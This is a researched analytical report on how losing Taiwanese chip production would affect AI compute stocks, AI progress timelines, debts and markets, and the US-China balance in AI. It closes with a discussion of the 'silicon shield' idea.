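According to *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race* (Tully, 2026), a partner at the investment firm Research Affiliates believes AI hardware is worthless in as little as three years. Cloud companies assume longer lives in their accounts. Amazon spread the cost of a server over three years until January 2020 and then over four, and SiliconANGLE reports that the three largest cloud companies now use six. In *How long can Big Tech's AI bet really last?* (2025), DeStefano estimates that AI chips can physically last five to 10 years but make economic sense for only three to five. In the same article, Bader expects chips to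 be useful for training models for 18 to 24 months and then for running finished models for another five years.

An accelerator usually becomes uneconomic because a better one goes on sale. Nvidia's B200 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 from 2020, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, so a company with a limited electricity supply can gain a lot by replacing old chips. If it could not buy new ones, it would have no reason to switch off the old ones, and the electricity planned for new data centres could run them. Scarcity already has some of this effect. Digital Citizen reported that rental prices for older Nvidia chips rose in 2026, which suggests they can earn money for more than three years.

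The same reasoning applies to training. For the five AI chip designs since the V100, from Nvidia and others, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and its last use to train a frontier model, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. Developers moved on because they could buy better chips. In a long halt, they would have to keep using Blackwells and Rubins, so they would probably train frontier models on these chips for longer.

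During a halt, the relevant limit would be physical failure, and the evidence on that is fairly encouraging:

- The head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100s, and Google has claimed to have eight-year-old TPUs in full use, according to the software engineer Goedecke.
- Microsoft's cloud business retired machines with three older Nvidia chips seven to nine years after the chips' launch, according to ornncompute, in *On GPU Depreciation*.
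- Goedecke also found an online comment about a university cluster in which fewer than 20% of the chips had failed in six years. That is less than 4% a year.

None of this is systematic data. Nvidia and the cloud companies benefit when investors believe that chips last, and counting from a chip's launch overstates the age of the many units bought later. The older chips also ran cooler. An A100 draws up to 400 watts, while the newest accelerators draw 1,000 or more, and nobody has yet run those for six years.

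New chips can fail early, too. *GPU Useful Life*, a set of anonymous research notes, cites an estimate that 15% of installed Blackwells have to go back to the manufacturer, mostly because of faults that appear soon after installation. Customers normally get replacements, but after a cutoff there might be none. Chips delivered in the final quarter before the cutoff would make up about 20% of the stock, so losing 15% of them would reduce the total by about 3%. A retirement rate of 10% a year therefore looks somewhat pessimistic for failures alone, but reasonable after allowing for the lack of replacements.

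Because most of the installed computing power is in recent chips, operators would have some time even if the shortest estimates of chip life were right. Suppose that every accelerator stopped working exactly three years after delivery. With past growth of 2.5 times a year, only 6% of all the computing power ever delivered would be more than three years old at the cutoff. After a one-year halt, 84% of it would still be working, and after two years 60%. The large purchases made in the year before the cutoff would then reach the age limit, and nothing would be left by the end of the third year. With a six-year life, 94% would still be working at that point. The lifespan of accelerators therefore matters little in a one-year halt but is very important in a four-year halt.

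### Spare parts and competition for wafers

Accelerators that still work become unusable if other parts of their servers fail. An AI data centre also needs network switches, network cards, ordinary processors, storage, cooling and power equipment, according to Epoch AI. TSMC makes many of the chips in this equipment, including Nvidia's switch chips, and Taiwanese companies assemble much of the rest. A Blackwell rack connects 72 accelerators through its own switches, so a shortage of one cheap part could make many expensive accelerators unusable.

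The model leaves out these parts, so it overstates how much computing power would remain. Some accelerators in warehouses might never go into service because a switch or a board was missing, and existing servers would become harder to repair each year. Operators could compensate by stripping broken servers for parts, as airlines do with old aircraft. This would work best for companies with many identical machines.

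AI chip designers would also have to compete with other customers for capacity at factories outside Taiwan. Apple alone probably used more 3 nm wafers in 2025 than the four main AI chip designers together, according to Epoch AI. Carmakers would compete less directly, because most of their chips use older processes, but they buy memory from the same three companies that supply it for AI accelerators.

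Because AI companies compete with other buyers for wafers, the share of accelerator production that survives could differ greatly from the share of wafer production that survives. If 10% of the world's advanced wafers were still available and AI companies received 12% of those, their share in 2025, they would have a tenth of their former supply. If governments gave them every wafer, they would have more than 80% as many as they used in 2025, though a smaller share of what they use now. Phone makers would then get no advanced chips, and Apple, the largest customer of TSMC's Arizona site, would object. AI companies would also need designs that suited those factories and enough packaging capacity to finish the chips, so giving them the wafers would help little in the first year.

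## How less computing power would affect AI development

If no more chips left Taiwan, AI companies would after one year have 40% of the computing power they had expected, and after two years 16%, assuming that the stock would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold a year. How much this slowed AI progress would depend on how companies used the chips they had and how much of the shortfall better software could make up.

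### Dividing up the remaining chips

AI developers use compute for research and for inference, which means running finished models for customers. Research includes large training runs, which produce new models, and many smaller experiments, which test ideas before a company commits to a large run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including about $2 billion on inference. Most of the other $5 billion paid for experiments and other research, and the rest for the final training runs of models that OpenAI released.

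Figures on how AI companies divide their computing power are scarce. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, use illustrative numbers to show what a company might disclose. Their hypothetical company uses 66% of its compute to make its models more capable. If it deliberately slowed down, that share would fall to 20%, and 51% would go to serving customers. A company that could not buy chips would similarly have to choose which uses of compute to cut.

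A company that needed cash would probably protect its paying customers, because inference earns money immediately, while research earns money only when a better model goes on sale. It might restrict free users first, as OpenAI did in March 2025 when a new image generator overloaded its systems, and then postpone its more speculative experiments. A richer company such as Google could keep more of its research going, and its rivals would be afraid of falling behind.

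Prices would rise too. Epoch AI found that demand for tokens, the small units of text that models process, already appears to be growing much faster than supply. Suppose that a 1% rise in price reduces demand by ε%. If supply is fixed, the price has to rise by a factor of

(demand at the old price / supply)^(1/ε)

If demand at the old price reached 2.5 times the supply, the price would rise about 1.6-fold with a price elasticity of demand (ε) of 2, 2.5-fold with ε = 1, and more than sixfold with ε = 0.5. The elasticity is unknown and surely differs between customers. A software company that relies on AI agents would pay far more to keep them than most people would pay for a chatbot.

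Companies that already owned chips would gain from a shortage. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) reports that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta own large data centres, while OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly rented theirs. A long fixed-price contract would protect a renter almost as well as ownership, but only if the chips were already running and not still on order in Taiwan. Start-ups and universities that rent by the hour would have to pay the higher price at once.

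The leading AI developers could keep increasing their computing power for a while by outbidding other users for existing chips, because they use less than half of the world's AI computing power, by Epoch AI's estimate. If they used a third of it, they could triple their computing power without any new chips. The world's total stock would normally take about 14 months to triple.

Governments would compete for chips as well. *The EU has a US$2 trillion Taiwan problem* (Leonard, 2026) describes an exercise in which European officials considered what would happen if Taiwan's chip exports fell by half. The officials were confident their economies would cope. Delegates representing Taipei and Washington then told them the United States would get all the remaining chips, because Taiwan depends on US military support.

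### Debts and contracts that assume more chips

Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and related infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. AI companies have signed contracts on the assumption that this kind of growth will continue. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. They included a contract worth about $300 billion with Oracle, a cloud company that has borrowed heavily to build the data centres. Much of this spending is for accelerators that TSMC has not yet made.

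A cutoff would affect lenders differently depending on what their loans had paid for. CoreWeave, for example, has borrowed against accelerators and its customers' contracts. Accelerators that were already running would probably become more valuable and make those loans safer. But a half-finished data centre with a power connection and no accelerators would earn almost nothing, and its owner would still owe interest. Customers would be unlikely to pay for computing power they never received, so much of the loss would fall on cloud companies, builders and their lenders.

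Share prices would fall before most of these debts came due. TSMC's ten largest customers were worth a combined $14 trillion on the stock market in early 2026, according to Bloomberg Economics. A 30% fall would wipe out more than $4 trillion. In January 2025, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day after a cheap model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek made investors doubt future demand for chips. During a cutoff, investors would know that Nvidia was about to run out of products to sell.

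Unprofitable AI developers rely on investors to pay for their compute. If a cutoff of Taiwan's chips left them unable to raise more money, they would have to move chips from research to paying customers or give up some of the chips they rented. Even after the cutoff ended, lenders might hesitate to finance new data centres that depended on the same factories. But companies with working chips would have earned unusually high profits during the cutoff and could pay for some expansion themselves.

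The immediate effect on the US economy might be smaller than the fall in investment suggests. Carpinelli and her co-authors, economists at the Bank of Italy, found that American purchases of computers and related equipment grew at an annualised rate of 104% in the first quarter of 2025. Much of the equipment was imported, so it added less to GDP than to spending. If accelerators stopped arriving, investment would fall, but imports would fall too, offsetting part of the effect on GDP. The lasting loss would come from construction work and from the AI services that the new data centres would have sold. Carpinelli and her co-authors expect those services eventually to add about as much to GDP as the investment itself.

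### What a Taiwan war would cost the world

Bloomberg Economics is also the source of the $10.6 trillion estimate for a war over Taiwan. Its February 2026 report, which Insurance Journal (2026) reprinted, puts the first-year loss at 9.6% of world GDP if the United States and China fight each other. The economists combine three kinds of damage:

1. Missing chips. Without Taiwan, the world loses 62% of its cutting-edge logic chips and 31% of less advanced ones. In a war China also stops exporting chips, and disrupted shipping hits other producers. Outside China, output of advanced electronics falls by 75% and output in other industries that use chips falls by 65%.
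2. Lost trade. The United States and China stop trading, American allies and China impose 50% tariffs on each other, and the fighting disrupts ports in East Asia.
3. Financial panic. Market volatility jumps by about as much as it did after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

The economists assume that a factory's output falls as much as its chip supply. They then estimate the effect on other industries, such as metal producers that supply carmakers. To avoid counting the same loss twice, they use only the larger of the chip shock and the trade shock in each industry.

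The method has changed little since the first version in January 2024, which The Day's *Price tag for a war over Taiwan* reprinted.

| Estimate | January 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First-year cost of a war | About $10 trillion, 10.2% of world GDP | $10.6 trillion, 9.6% |
| First-year cost of a blockade | 5% | 5.3% |
| Cost of a war if all chip-using production stopped | 14% | More than 15% |

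In June, Leonard reported a newer Bloomberg Economics figure of more than 8% for a war, without explaining why it was lower.

The blockade estimate is a better guide to the cost of losing the chips, because the chip shortage causes most of the damage in that scenario. A loss of 5.3% would be about $5.9 trillion, a little over half the cost of the war. Both scenarios last a full year, although the economists think a real blockade would end much sooner.

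Neither figure captures much of the effect on AI, because the model includes lost production of goods that contain chips but not the value of research that never happens. Bloomberg Economics also warns that a crash in AI shares and a slump in investment could make the loss larger than its model estimates.

### Whether progress would slow by years

The argument for a long delay has three premises:

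1. AI progress has depended on rapid growth in compute.
2. Losing Taiwan would stop most of that growth for several years.
3. Nothing else could replace the missing compute in that time.

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) argue that an invasion of Taiwan would drastically cut the supply of AI chips "for many years", partly because other chipmakers would have no free capacity. They add that even without a war, the risk of one could reduce output by discouraging investment in Taiwan.

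The delays in moving production abroad support the second premise, at least if a blockade is long or fabs are damaged, but the third premise is much more doubtful.

#### Better algorithms

Better algorithms let developers get the same result with less computing power. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, each chip becomes about 2.8 times as useful every year (2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8). If the number of chips also grows 2.5-fold in a year, "effective compute", the number of chips multiplied by the usefulness of each, grows about sevenfold.

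During a halt, effective compute would still grow 2.8-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, that is a little over half the normal sevenfold pace (ln 2.8 / ln 7 ≈ 0.53), so a year without new chips would set developers back by about six months. The delay would be roughly four to seven months across the study's range for the halving time, 5 to 14 months.

This calculation is probably too optimistic, because researchers need compute to discover better algorithms. Some improvements also work best at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) attributes most of the algorithmic gains since 2012 to the move from an older type of neural network to the transformer, whose advantage grows as developers use more compute. Developers with a fixed number of chips would gain less from such a discovery.

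Other evidence is harder to interpret. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology, but newer chips and lower profit margins also reduce prices. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that capacity to run AI agents had grown faster than raw computing capacity, but much of the difference came from newer chips, whose supply a cutoff would stop.

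DeepSeek is the best-known example of a developer that got strong results from limited computing power. In 2024 it trained a model nearly as good as the best American ones using about 2,000 H800 chips, a weakened version that Nvidia had made for China. Shortages can push engineers to use compute more efficiently, but DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that year that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

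#### AI that does AI research

AI systems do a growing share of the research that improves them, and Anthropic has begun to publish measurements of that share at the company. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates from METR's figures that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. If growth in compute accounts for 0.47 of the historical pace, as in the estimate above, removing it would leave about 1.2 times that pace (1.7 − 0.47). Even with no new chips, a company in Anthropic's position would still improve its models faster than developers did a few years ago.

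Human researchers need computing power only for experiments, but AI systems that do research also need it to operate. The more research AI systems do, the more a chip shortage limits both the number of researchers and the experiments they can run.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate the elasticity of substitution between research effort and compute. A value above 1 means that more effort can largely make up for a lack of compute, while a value near zero means that it hardly helps. The basic model gave an estimate of about 2.6, but the estimate was about zero under the assumption that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. The data are insufficient to determine which assumption is right, and that question is the most important uncertainty about how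 long a halt would delay AI.

A halt might make the second assumption less of a problem. If nobody could train much larger models, experiments would not have to keep growing to stay relevant to the largest models.

#### Government pooling and military spending

A government could also combine several companies' chips in one project. The Defense Production Act already lets the US president require companies to put government orders first. If four equally large developers combined their compute, the project would have four times as much as any one of them, an increase that normally takes about 18 months. This would be a one-time gain. The companies use different chips in data centres that are far apart, so engineers would have to rewrite software and might not be able to use all the chips for a single training run.

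War would probably increase military spending on AI, but the extra money could not immediately relieve a chip shortage. At first it would mostly divert compute from civilian users, and armed forces might use that compute to run existing models for intelligence or weapons instead of training better ones. Over several years, military money could help pay for fabs and packaging plants outside Taiwan. A war could also slow AI for reasons unrelated to chip supply, such as cyberattacks on data centres.

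A halt in chip production lasting years could therefore plausibly delay AI development by years if research depends heavily on increasingly large experiments. A halt of a few months would more likely delay it by a similar period or less, provided investors keep funding the industry.

### Forecasts that include a war

Most forecasts of AI progress leave out war over Taiwan. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders include it in theirs, which they wrote for a 2023 essay contest. They define transformative artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, and they require its use on a large scale. They divide the path to it into ten events, estimate the chance of each one given the events before it, and multiply:

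0.60 × 0.40 × 0.16 × 0.60 × 0.46 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.004

The result is a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by 2043. The second 0.70 is the chance that war does not delay it past that deadline. The two forecasters put the chance of a severe war by 2042 at 40%, mostly because of Taiwan, and the chance that such a war would cause that delay at 75% (1 − 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.70). If war were impossible, the final estimate would rise only to about 0.6%, so Taiwan has very little effect on the paper's conclusion. The lowest number, 0.16, is the chance that AI doing a person's work will cost less than $25 an hour.

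The war estimate also depends on transformative AGI arriving late in the period, when a few years' delay could push it past 2043. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders advise readers who expect AGI within 5 or 10 years to lower their estimate of the risk substantially. Spread evenly over 19 years, a 40% chance of war is about 2.7% a year, or about 5% over two years. The near-term risk could be higher, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also expect progress towards AGI to make war more likely.

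In their paper, they consider it unlikely that AI will greatly speed up its own development before it becomes transformative. METR's estimate for Anthropic is evidence against that view.

A different argument appeared on online forums around the start of 2026. It went roughly like this:

1. China might attack or blockade Taiwan for reasons unrelated to AI, such as domestic politics or Xi Jinping's wish to achieve unification in his lifetime.
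2. Advanced AI might not arrive until the 2030s.
3. A war could therefore come first and change the course of AI development, so forecasters should include it or state that they have left it out.

The second premise drew on a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*. With one forecaster's median settings, the model put superintelligence in 2034. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the group's forecasters, objected at the time that his own estimate was earlier.

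The group has since shortened its forecasts twice. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company with an automated coder would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In the November update, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. A company would prefer this system to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

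If these dates are right, war is much less likely to come first, and the forum argument is much weaker. Its advice to state the assumption about war is still sound. The new dates depend heavily on METR's estimate for a single company, and the group's forecasts have moved by years in both directions since *AI 2027* appeared in 2025. If the dates move later again, the risk of war in the meantime will grow.

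A cutoff could also change the 2027 forecast. If a superhuman AI researcher were 12 months away and chip supplies stopped now, the remaining work would take about 17 months at a pace of 1.2 instead of 1.7. It would take almost two years if progress fell to 53% of its current pace, and could take longer if experiments had to keep growing.

Widespread use would probably be delayed longer. A company needs only enough chips to build and run the first such system, but replacing workers across the economy would take vastly more. Stewart cites an upper-bound estimate from Epoch AI that nearly two billion AI agents could soon exist if they ran on cheap models. Without new chips, customers could run far fewer agents, especially if the most capable models needed more compute for each one.

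## Whether the United States or China would lose more

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would harm Western AI much more than Chinese AI, and could even reverse the West's lead in AI chips and give China a decisive advantage. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research group; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang founded Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models.

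Their argument has three premises:

1. The United States gets almost all of its new AI compute from Taiwan.
2. China increasingly makes its own.
3. China's factories would keep running during a war.

Even if all three are true, "more harm" could mean losing more chips or money than a rival, losing ground to it, or taking longer to recover. The United States could do worse by one of these measures and China by another.

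The first premise is well supported. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that one Taiwanese foundry, TSMC, makes most of the chips in American data centres. This dependence is growing. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* reports that TSMC makes even OpenAI's first in-house chip, Jalapeño.

The second premise is true of new chips. Hendrycks and his co-authors write that China spends about as much on chip manufacturing each year as the United States set aside in the entire 2022 CHIPS Act, which included roughly $50 billion in chip subsidies. The United States has barred Chinese AI companies from most of TSMC's advanced processes, and Chinese regulators are considering a ban on local companies using foreign foundries for advanced chips, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

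But most of the AI chips already in China passed through Taiwan. These include Nvidia chips, both legally bought and smuggled, and Huawei accelerators with TSMC dies. *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race*, an essay on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, states the premise more cautiously, saying that the United States would be much more vulnerable if China freed itself from Taiwan's factories significantly faster.

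### Each country's share of AI compute

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself. The estimate, based on customs records and data on domestic production, gives the United States 7.2 times as much compute as China. Dan Wang of Stanford University gives a similar figure, "roughly seven times", in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, though he may be relying on the same data.

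Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* gives a lower figure, estimating that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025 and that their share had been falling. This count leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100 equivalents by then, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the median to 5% of the world total of 20 million gives about 1.7 million, or 8%, which is fairly close to the customs-based figure.

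The amount of smuggling is the weakest part of these estimates. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) write in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of server and cooling power, so 1.5 gigawatts could run roughly a million of them. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own figures for Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds because China discloses so little.

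These figures all exclude chips that Chinese developers rent in other countries, so they understate how much compute those developers can use in peacetime. In a war, though, American and allied governments would probably end the rentals, leaving China with the chips on its own territory.

### How the ratio would change

As an invented example of how a cutoff could change the two countries' relative positions, suppose the United States has 8 units of compute and China has 1. After the cutoff, the United States adds none, while China adds 0.5 units in the first year and 1 in the second.

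- At the start the ratio is 8 / 1 = 8.
- After one year it is 8 / 1.5 ≈ 5.3.
- After two years it is 8 / 2.5 = 3.2.

The United States has not lost a single chip, but its lead has shrunk by more than half.

The published estimates allow the same calculation. If the world has 50 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2026, the United States would have 36 million (72%) and China 5 million (10%). Huawei should make about 880,000 in 2026, and a memory shortage will probably prevent fast growth, so the main case assumes that all Chinese companies together add 1 million a year.

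| Case | At the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented numbers | 8 | 5.3 | 3.2 |
| Cutoff, China adds 1 million a year | 7.2 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| Cutoff, China adds 1 million, then 2 million | 7.2 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Cutoff, China's production stops too | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| No cutoff, both stocks grow 2.5-fold a year | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| No cutoff, the US stock grows 2.5-fold a year and China adds only its own 1 million | 7.2 | 15 | 32 |

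The American lead shrinks much more slowly than in the invented example because China's factories would really add about a fifth of the country's existing stock in the first year, rather than half. The figure of 5 million for China may also be too high, since its share has been falling. If China had 4 million, the ratio would start at 9 and fall to 6 after two years. Retiring 10% of each country's older chips every year would lower the main case's ratio only slightly, from 5.1 to 4.9.

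The last two rows show what the United States could expect without a cutoff. If China keeps getting a tenth of the world's chips, the ratio stays at 7.2, and a two-year cutoff would reduce the American lead by less than a third. If China can get no foreign chips, the ratio grows to 32, and a cutoff that leaves it at 5.1 would reduce the lead by more than four-fifths. So the better American export controls work, the more the United States has to lose from a cutoff.

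How well the controls will work is uncertain. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, considers one future in which Washington trades them away in deals with Beijing and another in which it enforces them strictly, and expects an outcome between the two. If so, the ratio without a cutoff would probably also fall between the last two rows.

The number of missing chips gives the clearest support for the claim in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the West would suffer much more. After a year the United States would have 36 million H100 equivalents instead of 90 million, a shortfall of 54 million, or 60%. China would be 6.5 million short if it had expected to keep its tenth of world supply, and not short at all if it had expected to rely on its own factories. The United States would lose far more chips in either case. But the percentage losses are similar in the first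 case (60% and 52%), so the claim depends heavily on the assumption that China had expected to rely on its own factories.

#### Whether China could overtake

The claim that an invasion could reverse the West's advantage is much harder to support. To catch up, China would need another 31 million H100 equivalents, which would take 31 years at 1 million a year. If its output doubled every year, it would add 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 million, reaching 31 million after five years. That growth is conceivable, since Epoch AI's optimistic forecast for Huawei is 12–18 million in 2030 alone. But China would overtake the United States only if the optimistic forecast came true in wartime and the United States got almost no new chips for five years.

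A single Chinese project could catch up with an American company sooner than China as a whole could catch up with the United States. If, after a year, Beijing put all 6 million of China's H100 equivalents into one project, while five hypothetical American companies split their country's 36 million equally, each company would have 7.2 million, only 20% more than the Chinese project. Washington could respond by combining American companies' chips too.

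Beijing would also have trouble combining chips that are scattered across many sites and come from different designers. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

A lead in compute also doesn't translate into an equal lead in AI. At 2.5-fold annual growth, a stock 7.2 times as large is about two years ahead (ln 7.2 / ln 2.5 ≈ 2.2), yet Wang puts American developers only six to nine months ahead of their Chinese competitors. Chinese developers can learn from published research and train their models on the answers of American ones, which takes fewer chips than being first. They would catch up more easily if American companies could no longer train much larger models. With a compute ratio of 5, American models could therefore have only a very small lead, although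 American companies could still run several times as many copies.

### Whether China's factories would keep running

The third premise has received the least attention. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an essay from an online forum, defends it. The essay accepts that an American blockade or other wartime disruption would make production harder, but argues that stopping production would be difficult without bombing the fabs.

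China's fabs would be safer than Taiwan's. They draw on a national grid that runs mostly on Chinese coal, so a blockade could not cut off their power within weeks. SMIC's most advanced fabs are in Shanghai, about 700 km from Taipei and within range of American missiles. But in the CSIS war games, American forces struck the mainland only at the highest level of escalation, and an American president would have to weigh the risk of nuclear war before ordering such an attack.

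Sanctions are a more likely threat, because SMIC relies on foreign equipment. YMTC, a Chinese memory maker, provides some evidence of what happens when suppliers leave. In October 2022, American companies withdrew their engineers from YMTC to comply with new export controls. YMTC had to slow its expansion, but it kept making chips and later replaced some of the foreign equipment with Chinese machines.

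A war would be a harder test, because in 2022 YMTC could still buy from Japan and Europe. Japanese photoresist may be the most urgent problem, because it usually keeps for less than a year and a fab cannot store enough for a long war. Machines would fail more gradually as spare parts ran out. In recent years, Chinese companies have bought far more equipment than they immediately needed, partly to prepare for this.

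High-bandwidth memory (HBM) would be the first limit on China's AI chip production, because wartime patrols and sanctions would make it harder to smuggle in more once Huawei used up its stockpile. In the main case, therefore, China's output does not grow.

The premise is plausible for the first year and doubtful after that, but it has only a modest effect on the ratio. If the war halved China's output, the ratio would be 6.5 after one year and 6.0 after two, compared with 6.0 and 5.1 if production continued normally. China makes so few accelerators relative to the existing American stock that even a complete halt in its production would change the balance only slowly.

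### Losses outside AI

China depends on Taiwan for much more than accelerators. It imported about $385 billion worth of chips in 2024, more than it spent on foreign crude oil, and Taiwan was the largest supplier. Mainland China and Hong Kong together bought about half of Taiwan's chip exports. Chinese factories put many of these chips into phones, laptops and other goods, and export a large share of those goods. American export controls do not restrict most of this trade.

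In 2022 the consulting firm McKinsey estimated the damage if companies could get no chips from Taiwan. It did the study for the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which kept the report confidential until The New York Times described it in February 2026. After Russia invaded Ukraine, White House officials had urged the industry to study its exposure to Taiwan, according to Mickle's *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*.

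| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Loss as a share of economic output | 11% | 16% |
| Loss in dollars | $2.5 trillion | $2.8 trillion |

The report called this the largest economic crisis since the Great Depression. It assumed Taiwan's factories stopped completely, and found that many of the biggest American technology companies had enough chips to operate for several months. Mickle does not say how long the stoppage lasts in the study, or whether the losses include sanctions and fighting. The association was seeking federal subsidies for chip factories at the time, so it had a reason to welcome large loss estimates, although it did not publish them.

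The dollar figures are also out of date. They imply a US economy of about $23 trillion and a Chinese economy of about $17.5 trillion, roughly their sizes in 2021. The US economy has since grown much faster in dollars, and by 2025 it was worth about $30 trillion, compared with a little under $20 trillion for China's. At the same percentages, the United States would lose $3.3 trillion and China $3.1 trillion. The US loss would then be slightly larger in dollars, though China would still lose a larger share of its economy.

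More recent estimates also show that China's economy is more exposed. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the United States. It traced chips through both economies using input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. In the McKinsey study, China's percentage loss is only about 1.5 times America's. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war would reduce GDP by 16.7% in China and 6.7% in the United States, counting lost trade as well as disrupted chip supply.

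McKinsey's report predates the AI boom, so it omits the American investment, share prices and revenue that now depend on accelerators. China has much less of each. Its six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI. An updated report would probably show a larger American loss, but China would still have far more factories short of ordinary chips.

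China could therefore lose less AI compute than the United States but more of its economy. The McKinsey figures do not contradict Hendrycks and his co-authors, who are writing about AI. But they believe a country's economic power may come to depend on how many AI chips it has. If so, American losses would become more important as AI did more of the economy's work. If AI spread slowly, losses in ordinary manufacturing would matter more, and China would be worse off.

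### Who would recover first

The United States has better prospects than China for producing AI chips, provided it can package them. TSMC's first Arizona fab could make the processors for 2.4 million Blackwells a year with part of its capacity. Each Blackwell equals a little over two H100s, so the total would be more than 5 million H100 equivalents, at least five times China's assumed output. However, packaging for these chips is unlikely to be ready outside Taiwan before 2028.

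Suppose the cutoff began at the start of 2027 and the Arizona supply chain reached that level in 2029. The ratio would be 5.1 at the end of 2028 and about 5.2 a year later, so the US lead would have stopped shrinking. But if China's output doubled each year, the ratio would fall to about 3.5 by the end of 2029, and Arizona would need to expand quickly to keep it from falling further.

The Council on Foreign Relations is less hopeful. It cites shortages of labour and water in Arizona and doubts that Taiwanese investment there will make a real difference before AI competition reaches a decisive stage. Planned spending on American chip plants is around $200 billion through 2030, but Mickle reports that the United States would still have only about 10% of world chip production in 2030 because other countries are building so much.

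China could also slow the American recovery. More than 5% of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy comes from China, as does about 90% of the rare earths they need (Ruberry, *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China*, 2026). Even the smaller share could matter, because a fab can stop for lack of one cheap material. AEI's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) describes full American self-sufficiency as unrealistic and recommends mineral reserves and second suppliers that chipmakers have tested in advance. Both would have to be in place before a war to be of much use.

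China's recovery in AI would be slower because it still has to develop advanced lithography and make enough HBM. It might recover sooner in cars and household appliances, which mostly use older chips. Chinese foundries already make these in large numbers. Taiwan makes about a third of the basic chips in products such as cars and tractors, according to Mickle. But many of China's electronics factories work for foreign customers, who might not return while sanctions lasted, even after the factories had chips again.

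## Whether chip dependence deters an attack on Taiwan or invites one

The "silicon shield" is the claim that Taiwan's chip industry protects the island from attack. It combines two arguments:

- China would hold back because it needs Taiwan's chips and an attack would cut them off.
- The United States would fight to keep the chips, and China would hold back because it expects this.

Fear of losing Taiwanese chips and fear of American forces could each restrain China, even without the other.

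The technology journalist Craig Addison popularized the phrase "silicon shield". His article *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China* (2000) appeared a year before his book on the subject. He focused mainly on American dependence on Taiwan. IBM, Dell and Cisco relied on Taiwanese factories, so he expected an attack to wipe trillions of dollars off share prices. He thought this made US intervention "highly probable", although Washington had never promised it. His precedent was the 1991 Gulf War, which he thought was fought more for Kuwait's oil than for its independence.

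By 2009, when Addison made a documentary about the shield, Taiwanese companies had moved much of their laptop and phone production to mainland China. The film therefore emphasised the harm China would do to itself by attacking. *The Evolution of Taiwan's Silicon Shield* (Addison, 2022) compares this with mutually assured destruction in the Cold War. But Chih-Yuan Lu, a chip executive Addison interviewed, compared the industry to jade in the pocket of someone who cannot defend himself. It attracts robbers, and if two people fight over it, one may break it to stop the other from having it.

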